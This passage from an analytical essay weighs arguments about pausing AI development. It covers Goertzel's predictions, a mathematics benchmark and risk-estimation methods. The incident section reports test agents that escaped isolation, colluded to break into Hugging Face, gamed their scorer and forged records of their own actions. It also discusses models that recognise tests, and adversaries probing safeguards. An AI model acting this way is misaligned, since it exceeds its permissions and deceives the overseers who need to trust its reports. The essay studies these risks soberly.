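Goertzel could have relied on that burden alone, but he also tried to show that bigger language models would be fairly harmless. He said they had three strong limitations: they lack real inventive creativity, cope badly with highly novel situations, and cannot sustain long chains of careful original reasoning. He suggested that a machine would need all these abilities, plus some sort of agency, to be a genuine autonomous threat. He admitted that nobody yet knew the precise limits, but thought it "almost certain" that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would still be unable to make large creative leaps beyond their training data.

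He used the same claim to dismiss a headline about an AI system that had suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. He argued that terrorists have the information but lack the means to buy such chemicals. He also argued that a language model only produces variations on what it has seen, so any company asked to make one of the chemicals would recognise it. He attributed the 40,000 suggestions to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about eight months after the headline appeared. He accepted that an AGI capable of creative leaps could invent "horrifying new chemical warfare agents & worse".

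In a thought experiment about creativity, he wrote that a model trained only on music from before 1900 might produce a polyrhythmic Mozart but never Duke Ellington or John Coltrane. He also endorsed a challenge from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which was to train a model only on text from before a given year and have it discover a scientific principle that people found later.

Unsolved problems in mathematics now provide something close to Marcus's test, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that does not exist. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Paul Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He judged that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working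 time. They accepted only proofs written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the conjectures, and the other four models settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, and 172 of them, on 56 of the remaining conjectures, failed.

One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property. So do 3, 5, 6 and 7, and their largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, however small, some large enough set has a largest member below that fraction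 of 2ⁿ. Bloom then found a more natural way to express the argument using lattices (regular grids of points).

Astra's disproof is hard to reconcile with Goertzel's prediction that a society of language models would "just keep recycling relatively modest variations on things already done". It might still be a modest variation that mathematicians had missed for 95 years. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even famous problems may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts had not yet digested Astra's proofs. They also note that their benchmark measures how well a system solves problems rather than how well it finds them, and finding the right question is often the harder part of research. Jazz was not invented to answer a set question, so the results do not show that Astra could have invented it.

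Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), published on 1 September, describes AI breakthroughs in mathematics as "real but still fairly uncommon". That assessment soon needed updating, because the benchmark's own page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. Many came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The page lists solutions from anyone, with or without AI, so 17 is not any one system's score.

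Astra did better still in unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% when Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It reached 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. With that help and its highest effort setting, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

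Goertzel's claim about long chains of reasoning has held up worst. Astra's two successes within the budget took 15 and 16 hours of working time, and one of its disproofs of the 1931 conjecture took 84 hours. The checker would have rejected any proof with a faulty step. Goertzel had named creativity and long reasoning as the limits that would be hard to overcome without fundamental changes to the architecture, so much now depends on whether Astra's design counts as such a change.

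### Are the newer systems still language models?

Goertzel could reply that it does. His forecast for GPT-5 and GPT-6 had an exception, "unless OpenAI starts constructing radically different sorts of cognitive architectures" and selling them under the GPT label. Developers have added to the methods they used in 2023. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described one addition in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted on his blog. Laboratories now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and code puzzles, and the models develop strategies that look to people like reasoning. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes another addition, a loop in which a system repeatedly improves a program for the task at hand, as the defining theme of 2025.

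This probably does not amount to a radically different architecture. Karpathy was describing a new stage in training language models, not a replacement for them. The evidence about tools is mixed. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models a command line, helper agents, persistent memory and a library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but they report that on another set of open conjectures, neither the library nor the more elaborate agent software improved on a simple agent with minimal tools. On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the surrounding software made a large difference to Astra's score.

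Even if the reply were right, it would do little to support the objection to the pause. The institute asked laboratories to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", whatever their design, so the pause would have covered a new architecture that overcame Goertzel's limits. If Astra is such an architecture, the exception he allowed for in 2023 has occurred, and his reassurance about GPT-6 no longer applies. If Astra is only a language model with more training, he was wrong about what language models could learn to do.

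Goertzel still holds, as he did in 2023, that language models are not enough, though the reasons he stresses have changed somewhat. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, he called its Pro version a remarkable technical achievement. But TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI* also quotes him as writing that such models "utterly lack the creative and inventive spark" of human intelligence at its best. By then he also stressed that they do not ground their knowledge in experience or keep learning after release. He had not listed either ability in 2023 as necessary for an autonomous threat. A model might lack both and still be dangerous, so even if he is right that current models lack them, these limits cannot simply replace the earlier ones in his argument.

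Goertzel did foresee some of the progress in mathematics. In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* (2026), he expected AI to contribute to long-unsolved problems that year and thought mathematics might be one of the next fields in which it became superhuman. He thought truly novel art would come from going beyond standard language models. In May he repeated that scaling up language models will not produce full human-level AGI, but added that major breakthroughs might be close (AGI Society, *AGI-26 Confirms Keynote Speakers and Expanded Lineup for San Francisco Conference*, 2026). In a debate with Liron Shapira, who thinks AI may well destroy humanity, he predicted that AGI would arrive in 2029, according to the chapter list in Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

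Other researchers still share his doubts. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* includes the objection that language models have absorbed every book about driving but still cannot drive a car, and that they stop learning after training. The narrow claim that language models alone will not become AGI may therefore be true, but it is hard to test. After executives at Nvidia and OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived, the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, compared Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence. Its report, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), concedes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. In 2023 Goertzel dismissed a Microsoft paper's claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI" as unfalsifiable because AGI has no formal definition, but his own claim that language models can never be upgraded into AGI has the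 same weakness.

### The objection without the premise about language models

Some signatories accepted much of the premise and still wanted a pause. Marcus, whose challenge Goertzel quoted with approval, signed the letter, and so did Bengio, who thought it technically wrong to say that GPT-4 would become autonomous. The premise removed at most one danger from the list, so it did not imply that the pause was unjustified.

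Goertzel wrote that pausing the training of language models would not block the path to a nasty AGI, because they are not on that path. This is in tension with his other claims. He called language models a research step towards AGI, expected them to serve as components of his own system, OpenCog Hyperon, and complained that a pause would slow progress towards more powerful AI. If bigger language models bring AGI closer, they also bring its dangers closer. He believed that AGI's benefits would be far larger than its dangers, but that is a separate judgement that needs its own defence.

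Without the premise, Goertzel can still say that the institute did not do what More's principle requires of anyone who wants a restriction. It gave no probability for any of the harms it feared, and it hardly considered the harm a pause could do, beyond promising that humanity could enjoy an "AI summer" with the systems it already had. For a reader who accepts More's presumption, this is a sufficient objection to the letter, though it would not be if the letter had supplied the missing estimates.

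His demand for an "immediate huge deadly threat" is harder to defend. The version of More's principle he quoted requires measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts" and does not mention immediacy. More's later ranking of threats favours immediate ones, but it also gives priority to irreversible harm. The principle could therefore justify some restriction if there were a moderate chance of very large, permanent harm, even years away.

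The timing does support his case against the shortest version of the pause. Six months from the letter would have ended in September 2023, nearly two years before GPT-5 and three before Astra, so the abilities he thought impossible did not appear in that time. They do more to weaken his case against an open-ended pause, which the letter's demand for justified confidence could have led to.

Without the premise, a pause also risks more harm. Goertzel described what a pause would halt as a useful commercial tool, and delaying such a tool does limited harm. A system that can settle a conjecture open since 1931 might also find treatments that people have missed, and delaying it could lead to deaths. But the same ability makes it much harder to believe that the system is no more dangerous than Reddit.

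## How the objectors estimated the risk of catastrophe

More's principle allows only restrictions that are proportionate to the harm they would prevent. As with the heart drug, judging this requires some idea of *p*, the chance that the technology turns out to be disastrous. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that weak forms of the precautionary principle and its rival in AI policy, the innovation principle, are compatible because both require counting the full loss from wrongly blocking an innovation. But two people who agree about that loss will still disagree about a halt if one thinks *p* is 1 in 1,000 and the other thinks it is 1 in 5.

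The Future of Life Institute gave no figure for *p*, the probability of catastrophe. In June 2023 More addressed the question in "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", his response to people who predicted that AI would destroy humanity. Wood quotes part of the essay in his reply, and More explains what he meant by it in a comment below.

### Krishnan's equation

More borrowed a way of estimating the risk from the writer Rohit Krishnan. In *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, Krishnan imitates the Drake equation, in which the astrophysicist Frank Drake multiplied a series of factors to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy we could detect. Krishnan multiplies the probabilities of the conditions that he thinks an AI system must meet to be a threat to humanity. Wood quotes eight of them from More's essay:

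1. The system has real intelligence, or at least behaves as if it does.
2. It is agentic, meaning that it has its own goals and acts of its own accord.
3. It can act in the world, which requires an accurate picture of how the world works.
4. It is uncontrollable.
5. It is unique, so no other AI competes with it.
6. It has an alien morality and does things that people would not consider fair or in their interest.
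7. It can improve itself.
8. It is deceptive. Otherwise people would see what it intended and switch it off.

If the conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. At 80% each, it is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The result is very sensitive to the inputs, as the second figure is more than forty times the first. Krishnan's original equation has a ninth condition, that the AI develops too fast for people to test and correct it. Including it at 50% would reduce the 0.4% to about 0.2%.

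Krishnan's own inputs gave a result well below most other estimates. He had started the post thinking worries about AI safety seemed silly, but wrote that listing the variables had made him "vastly more sympathetic" to people with those worries.

Even a 0.4% risk may be too large to ignore. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.4% chance that everyone dies amounts to 32 million expected deaths, and a 17% chance to more than 1.3 billion. Because More did not define "significant" probability, someone could accept the 0.4% estimate and still not know whether his principle permits a restriction.

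### When multiplying is valid

The probability that several conditions all hold is the product of each condition's probability given the ones before it. Multiplying eight separate estimates gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent, and these probably are not. For example, an AI able to improve itself is likely to become more intelligent, and one that can deceive people is harder to control.

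If the first condition has a 50% chance, and each of the other seven has a 90% chance once all the earlier ones are true, the chance of all eight is 0.5 × 0.9⁷, or about 24%. Each condition could still have only a 50% chance when considered alone, so eight 50% estimates could give either 0.4% or 24%, depending on how strongly the conditions are correlated. Correlation can also be negative. For example, a laboratory that catches a model lying may refuse to connect it to the internet, which makes the model less able to act in the world.

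Krishnan defended treating the conditions as independent by pointing out that an AI could be self-improving without being fast, or deceptive without being uncontrollable. This shows that the conditions are distinct, but distinct conditions can still be correlated, as height and weight are. He conceded that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1", a lesson he took from finance, but said he was considering AI that is smart enough to be dangerous but not godlike. He thought people could allow for any remaining correlation by keeping the other factors in mind as they estimated each one. That is correct, but it requires them to raise the later figures well above what they would give for each condition alone. People who forget to do this commit what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, in which they break an event into stages, give each a modest probability, and conclude from the small product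 that the event is unlikely.

The method can just as easily make survival look unlikely. If humanity had to get six things right to survive advanced AI, and had an independent 50% chance of each, it would have a 1.6% chance of surviving. Both calculations assume that every item on the list is necessary, but uniqueness, for example, may not be. Krishnan included it because he thought competition between AIs would protect people, as competition between humans has. He mentioned the counterargument that several AIs might cooperate, but said it existed "primarily in the realm of speculative fantasy".

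The estimate also depends on whether it covers one AI system or all the systems people will ever build. If each of 100 systems had an independent 0.4% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 33%. That chance would be lower if the systems had the same strengths and weaknesses, as successive models from one company often do. Krishnan acknowledged that most of his variables depend on time, and that an AI with several of these properties would probably appear eventually.

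### Several routes to catastrophe

Wood objected that More had considered only one way for AI to go wrong. He thought an AI system could also cause a catastrophe if someone hacked it, if its makers misconfigured it or overlooked a design flaw, if it met conditions they had not anticipated, or if it interacted badly with other AIs. He sorted the possible failures into four groups and said that people should add the probabilities instead of multiplying them.

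If four independent routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 19%. Adding the four chances gives 20%, which is slightly too high because it counts cases where more than one route leads to disaster more than once. Correlation between the routes lowers the total risk, whereas it raises Krishnan's product. If the same mistake opened all four routes together, the total risk would be only 5%.

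Wood complicates his own argument a few lines later by saying that a catastrophe would come from adverse developments in two or more of his factors. If there were four such factors at 5% each, and any two were enough, the chance of catastrophe would be only 1.4%. A full estimate adds the probabilities of complete routes, each of which is enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps within each route. Most of the disagreement is about which items are routes and which are steps.

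Wood's main point holds despite this complication. Suppose Krishnan's scenario really has a probability of 0.4%, and three other independent routes have a probability of 5% each. The total risk is still about 15%, so refuting the most dramatic scenario removes only a small part of it. The physicist Michael Nielsen similarly argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people have mistakenly dismissed existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies.

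More took this objection the most seriously of Wood's three. He wrote that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had avoided it after explaining the method in his essay, instead listing his own factors as obstacles to disaster without combining them into a number. He still thought this mostly suited the scenario he was addressing, in which AI itself destroys humanity. For the full range of AI risks, he agreed that Wood's additive approach "makes a lot of sense", and he doubted that they disagreed much, since they were discussing different sets of risks. He also admitted that most of his proposed safety measures related to the doom scenario, and that he could see why Wood had taken the obstacles to apply to every AI risk.

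Estimating one scenario at a time is reasonable. *Will AI end everything*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, did the same for a future controlled by bad AI agents, and said that an overall guess should account for other possibilities. But More's concession limits his essay's contribution to the argument about a pause. His list of obstacles gives reasons to think that one kind of catastrophe would be difficult to bring about, but without numbers it cannot show that *p* is low, even for that kind. More could rely on the burden of proof instead, but his case would then depend on the presumption in favour of innovation rather than on a finding that the risk is small.

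### The Hugging Face incident

In 2023 several of the conditions were speculative. Krishnan described ChatGPT as "entirely reactive" and thought AI models were so confused about history, geography and physics that they seemed to live in a parallel universe. An incident in July 2026 provided evidence about some of the conditions he had thought were missing.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It had tried to keep the agents (separate running copies of the models) off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra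 and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot".

The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can act of their own accord. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some stopped working on their own tasks and pursued whatever might help the group. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. It is less clear that the agents had goals of their own, as Krishnan's condition requires. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Krishnan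 had called it conjectural that an AI would develop further motives from the goal its makers gave it. These agents did adopt new aims, such as obtaining passwords, to get a passing score.

The agents could also act in the world, at least through computers. Krishnan had bet on robots as the way for AI to learn how the world works, but the agents broke into another company's servers without bodies. They still badly misunderstood how they were being scored. Most already had the answers they needed and kept attacking because they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their results.

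The evidence on deception is mixed. Some agents learned to forge the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained forged entries. All the forgeries they saw were small tests, although they could not rule out better ones that they had missed. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary under the same title, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the more serious exceptions, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description. Krishnan's condition concerns an AI that hides its intentions so that people will not switch it off, but these agents made little effort to hide their reasoning. However, a forged record meant to fool the scorer can also mislead a human supervisor.

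OpenAI eventually stopped the tests and quarantined the model chiefly responsible, so the incident did not show that the agents were uncontrollable. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. It later found that the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its existing monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. The investigators from METR and Redwood did not check the company's assessments. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant it was. Control depends on people using the safeguards they have and understanding the warnings, but Krishnan's equation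 treats it as a property of the AI.

Uniqueness now looks less necessary than he thought. Hundreds of agents cooperated, and competition between them did little to protect Hugging Face. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But most of the agents were copies of one model, and rival systems from different companies might behave differently.

The incident provides little or no evidence on the remaining conditions. Breaking into computers requires great skill, but it does not settle whether a system has general intelligence. OpenAI does not report that the agents retrained or redesigned themselves, so there is no evidence about self-improvement or about Krishnan's ninth condition, rapid development. The agents also did not show an alien morality in any strong sense. Many recognised that the attack was wrong and joined it anyway, which suggests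 that they understood human standards but did not reliably follow them. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its models had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Treating agency, ability to act and deception as certain, and leaving the other five conditions at 50%, would raise the product from 0.4% to about 3%. The evidence does not justify certainty about all three, so 3% is the most this update could support if the conditions are independent. But the incident also gives a reason to doubt that they are, because the agents ignored their instructions, broke into outside systems and forged records all to pass the test. OpenAI found that some agents pursued increasingly risky strategies as they put more reasoning effort into their tasks. If persistence and skill tend to make several of Krishnan's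 conditions true together, the probability of each later condition, given the earlier ones, should be much higher than 50%.

A single incident cannot show how strong that connection is, especially one that drew attention because so much went wrong at once. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, which anyone estimating the risk of catastrophe would most need to know.

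## Whether not building AI is the safe choice

Even if everyone agreed on the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity, they would still have to compare it with the chance of disaster without advanced AI. More, Goertzel and Bostrom have all objected that the case for halting AI weighs a dangerous technology against a present that only looks safe. Their objection takes three forms:

- People will go on dying of ageing and disease, and advanced AI might save many of them.
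- Humanity might go extinct in some other way, such as an engineered pandemic, that advanced AI could have prevented.
- A pause might turn into a permanent ban, and humanity would then never get the benefits.

Deaths from ageing add up with every day that AI is delayed. The risk of extinction from a cause other than AI also grows with delay, but probably very slowly. A permanent ban is relevant to the letter only if a six-month pause makes a ban more likely.

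### "We're all dying"

On 9 January 2026 the Human+ AI Project, which Vita-More runs, held an unmoderated online discussion between her, More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky. They debated superintelligence, not the 2023 letter. In her invitation, *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) complained that the debate about AGI had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration". She expected Yudkowsky to call for a global halt and More to argue from the proactionary principle.

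Max More stressed the risk of not using AGI. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose writer places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp", More said that we are all dying and that AGI could help prevent "the extinction of every person who's living due to aging". Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the recording, reports that he accepted that AI carries some risk but insisted that any calculation of existential risk include the harm of not building it.

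Goertzel had made the same point against the letter by quoting the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who said there may be a 10% chance that people will die if we build AGI but a 100% chance that they will die if we don't. In 2026 Bostrom reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in an interview with WIRED quoted by Futurism. He said it is even more probable that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because that has been the experience of the last several hundred thousand years.

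These remarks are memorable partly because they use "everyone dies" to mean both that each generation dies of old age, survived by its children and grandchildren, and that humanity goes extinct, leaving no one. Bostrom's interviewer, Steven Levy, objected that the two cases differ. The timing differs too, since a 30-year-old who will eventually die of old age can expect about fifty more years, which an AI catastrophe next year would take away. Bach's 100% matters only if AGI would cure ageing, because otherwise people die whether or not anyone builds it. Humanity survived for millennia without AI, so the history Bostrom appeals to is evidence against his position on extinction.

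The deaths are still real, and ageing is certain, unlike an AI catastrophe. Someone who cares only about people alive today will give this argument much more weight than someone who also cares about later generations.

### What the institute assumed about waiting

The charge that the letter ignored the dangers of the present is only partly fair. The Future of Life Institute did not want humanity to give up advanced AI, and people would have kept the systems they already had. During a six-month pause, they would have missed only the next improvements on GPT-4, which the institute could reasonably have judged a small loss.

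The pause letter did not mention the patients who might die during a pause or the other threats that better AI might avert. Leaving them out does not imply a belief that inaction is free of risk. The omission would have mattered little if the pause had ended on time, but could have mattered a great deal if the pause had become open-ended.

### Where trial and error stops working

More's defence of innovation depends on people learning from their mistakes. His June 2023 essay, in a passage Wood quotes, complained that precautionary regulation, by forbidding trial and error, "reduces learning and reduces the benefits that could have been realized". Wood replied by distinguishing "harm", a local failure, from "ruin", a global one. People can learn from a failure only if some of them survive it, recognise what went wrong and can still do something different. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug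 after it kills 5,000 patients, but no one would be left to withdraw an AI system that had killed everyone.

This is the main reply to the claim that building and not building are both just risks. It depends on recognising in advance which failures could be ruinous, and superintelligence may make that especially hard. In a November 2023 interview with the online magazine UnHerd, Bostrom said that a method for steering AI has to keep working after the system becomes smarter than its makers, when they may no longer understand what it is doing or why. He added that "we might need to get that right on the first try". Developers can practise on weaker systems, but success there might not carry over.

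More could answer that AI has so far caused plenty of harm but no ruin. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a local failure, and OpenAI learned from it that its safeguards could have greatly reduced the danger. This is trial and error working as he describes. But it worked because staff could stop the agents, and the worry about superintelligence is that they could not stop it.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the driver, you and the two family members with you. Almost anyone would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model. He grants that the model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but points out that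 releasing it risks eight billion lives instead of four, that nobody knows the probability of disaster, and that the driver, unlike Altman, asks the people he would put at risk.

The example assumes that the passengers are safe while they wait, which is what the objectors dispute. If one of them were bleeding to death on the way to hospital, jumping might be the better choice. Even then, a sensible passenger would first ask whether an ambulance could come from the other side, and how sure the driver was about the 1%.

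Häggström's historical precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them found this very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". Häggström's references date the report to 1946, so the people who approved the test, though they knew about the question, cannot have read this caution. The test went ahead, and we now know that ignition was impossible. Häggström finds a similar caution in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and called for further research.

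The physicists could at least calculate how a nuclear reaction spreads. AI developers rely mainly on testing models before release, and Häggström gives three reasons why this cannot show that a very capable model is safe. First, no finite set of tests covers every situation the model will meet. Second, a model that recognises a test may behave better, or appear less capable, than it will afterwards. Third, staff have to run the model to test it, which is dangerous if it can manipulate them. The Hugging Face attack, which took place during a test, illustrates this last problem, although the agents attacked computers instead of manipulating staff.

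He concludes from this that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model, whereas More puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict it. More has the better case when failures are recoverable, since society can test a harmless-looking product by using it. But if a failure would be ruinous, More's rule could mean that no one has sufficient proof of the danger until the catastrophe happens.

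### Sandberg's layers and Yudkowsky's answer

At the January debate, Sandberg took a position between More's and Yudkowsky's. He thought the risks were real and that nobody could prove a messy AI system perfectly safe, but that several imperfect safeguards together might make one safe enough. Engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because each safeguard has holes, like a slice of cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

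If four safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four. After about 7,000 attempts, there is an even chance that at least one has succeeded. If any action that gets past one safeguard also gets past the others, one attempt in ten succeeds and the extra layers add nothing. Sandberg conceded that layered safeguards eventually fail, and said the practical question is whether people can build enough layers.

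Yudkowsky answered by restating his conclusion, saying that the title of his book is not that AI "might maybe possibly kill you". According to Stellar Moments, he also gave a reason. He compared studying the inner workings of AI models to playing a clever game against an alien whose mind you have learned to read, when the alien is smarter than you and still getting smarter. Unlike an accident, an intelligent opponent searches for holes in safeguards, and each safeguard it learns to defeat may teach it something about the others. Layers of safeguards therefore protect people much better against careless or moderately capable systems than against a superintelligence trying to get through.

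More questioned why such an opponent should appear at all. He did not see why several AIs with different starting points, training and pressures would all behave in the same anti-human way, or why they would not settle for "good enough" and make tradeoffs. If he is right, some AIs could guard against others, which would give Sandberg an extra layer of protection. Yudkowsky answered a similar point by saying that a system with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much as a system with one would. He said that Bill Gates wants many things but will not give you personally a billion dollars. This shows that complicated goals do not produce kindness, but not that several AIs with conflicting goals would fail to check one another.

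On its page about the debate, the Human+ AI Project accuses Yudkowsky of treating speculation as prediction and of ignoring the feedback and oversight that shape real systems. The events of July 2026 give this some support, since OpenAI did contain its agents. But it did so only after several safeguards had failed together, and those agents were far less capable than the ones Yudkowsky fears.

Sandberg also distinguished threats by how much central control they need. Nuclear weapons need it because a market of private defenders cannot stop a missile, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers can keep computer viruses in check without anyone in charge. He suggested that AI lies somewhere in between. If so, layers of defense could handle most of its dangers while governments restricted the few most dangerous projects, and he would not have to choose between More's approach and Yudkowsky's.

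### Other dangers and other defences

Goertzel wrote in April 2023 that AGI might save humanity from extinction by engineering vaccines against bioweapons, shields against meteors and technologies against climate change. He thought scenarios in which we go extinct without AGI "at least as likely" as the few in which AGI destroys us, but he gave no figures. He also counted too many scenarios, because an extinction without AGI is a reason to build AGI only if AGI would have prevented it and people could not have prevented it by other means.

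Other measures can often reduce the dangers that AGI might protect against. Astronomers already track large asteroids, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. Vaccines, disease surveillance and checks on orders of synthetic DNA reduce the danger of an engineered pandemic. Mindplex reports that participants in the January debate discussed a "technological immune system" of such defences as an alternative to total control. Goertzel relied on such a defence when he dismissed the danger of AI-designed chemical weapons. AGI should get credit only for the risk reduction it could add to these measures, which may be large for new biological weapons but is probably tiny for asteroids.

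Bostrom's 2023 argument about the order of technologies is stronger. If synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and then superintelligence, humanity has to survive three dangerous transitions. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, he thinks it will deal with the other two dangers. If each transition carried a 10% risk of extinction (an invented figure), the total risk would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, with all three transitions and 10% if AI came first. Hurrying to build AI first could make it more dangerous, but the total risk would still be lower as long as the AI risk stayed below about 27%.

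Bostrom acknowledged that the real situation is more complicated, because people need time to prepare for AI. This form of the objection is strong against waiting indefinitely but weak against a short pause, which would be unlikely to change the order in which these technologies arrive. Suppose the dangers AI could remove carry a combined 0.1% chance of extinction per year. A six-month delay would then add about 0.05 percentage points to the total risk. If researchers used the time to lower the risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%, the pause would still reduce the overall danger. Over a thousand years, however, the 0.1% yearly risk would add up to about 63%.

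Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction for the sake of continued AI development, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might protect us from it. Häggström describes the highest such risk a person would tolerate as their "Faust parameter". Judged by extinction risk alone, accepting a 2% risk makes sense only if advanced AI would lower the other risks by at least two percentage points. Häggström would not name his own figure, but thought the current risk was well above it, in double digits. He also warned against applying the 2% to each new model separately, because 35 releases with an independent 2% risk each would more likely than not end in extinction.

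Progress toward superintelligence may also make the other dangers worse. Stellar Moments reports that Sandberg said he had nearly made a bioweapon with a language model's help. The anecdote is second-hand and lacks details, but he used it to illustrate that AI gives malicious people more power, which he presented as a more concrete near-term risk than superintelligence. Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also expects AI to increase the risk from biology and nanotechnology roughly until AGI arrives. If they are right, a pause at GPT-4 would have reduced some of the risks that Goertzel hoped AGI would remove.

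### Bostrom's permafrost

In the UnHerd interview, Bostrom said that "it would be tragic if we never developed advanced artificial intelligence", because he thinks every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence. He had begun to worry about a "permafrost", in which AI becomes so stigmatised that nobody can say anything positive about it and society in effect bans it permanently. He said humanity might then die out through synthetic biology without ever having developed advanced AI. He thought a permafrost was unlikely, but less so than a year earlier, because public and official attitudes had changed so quickly.

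The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* covered the interview under a headline in which doomers admitted to "Going Too Far". But Bostrom had said that AI was more dangerous than most people realised and that concern about it should rise slightly further, then stop rising. He worried that people move in herds and that nobody can direct a social panic precisely.

A permanent ban on AI would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, but only because it would be permanent. He does not count the collapse of a civilisation as one if another rises centuries later. By the same reasoning, a ban lifted after a hundred years would do great harm without being an existential catastrophe. This gives supporters of a pause a good reply, because later generations can end a ban that has lasted too long but cannot reverse an extinction.

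The reply fails if the ban also removes people's ability to change their minds. At the debate More argued that only a "global authoritarian regime" could stop AI development, and that such a regime would itself threaten humanity's future. Sandberg pointed out that AI is becoming smaller and more efficient, which makes it harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, which need huge enrichment plants. A lasting ban might therefore need more and more surveillance. But building AI does not avoid the danger of permanent tyranny either. Bostrom had told UnHerd that AI could let a government read its citizens' political opinions and make itself immune to overthrow. Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* reports that Mark Miller of the Foresight Institute, in a debate with Yudkowsky, argued that a pause would make it more likely that a single superintelligence would dominate the world, which he considers the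 greatest danger.

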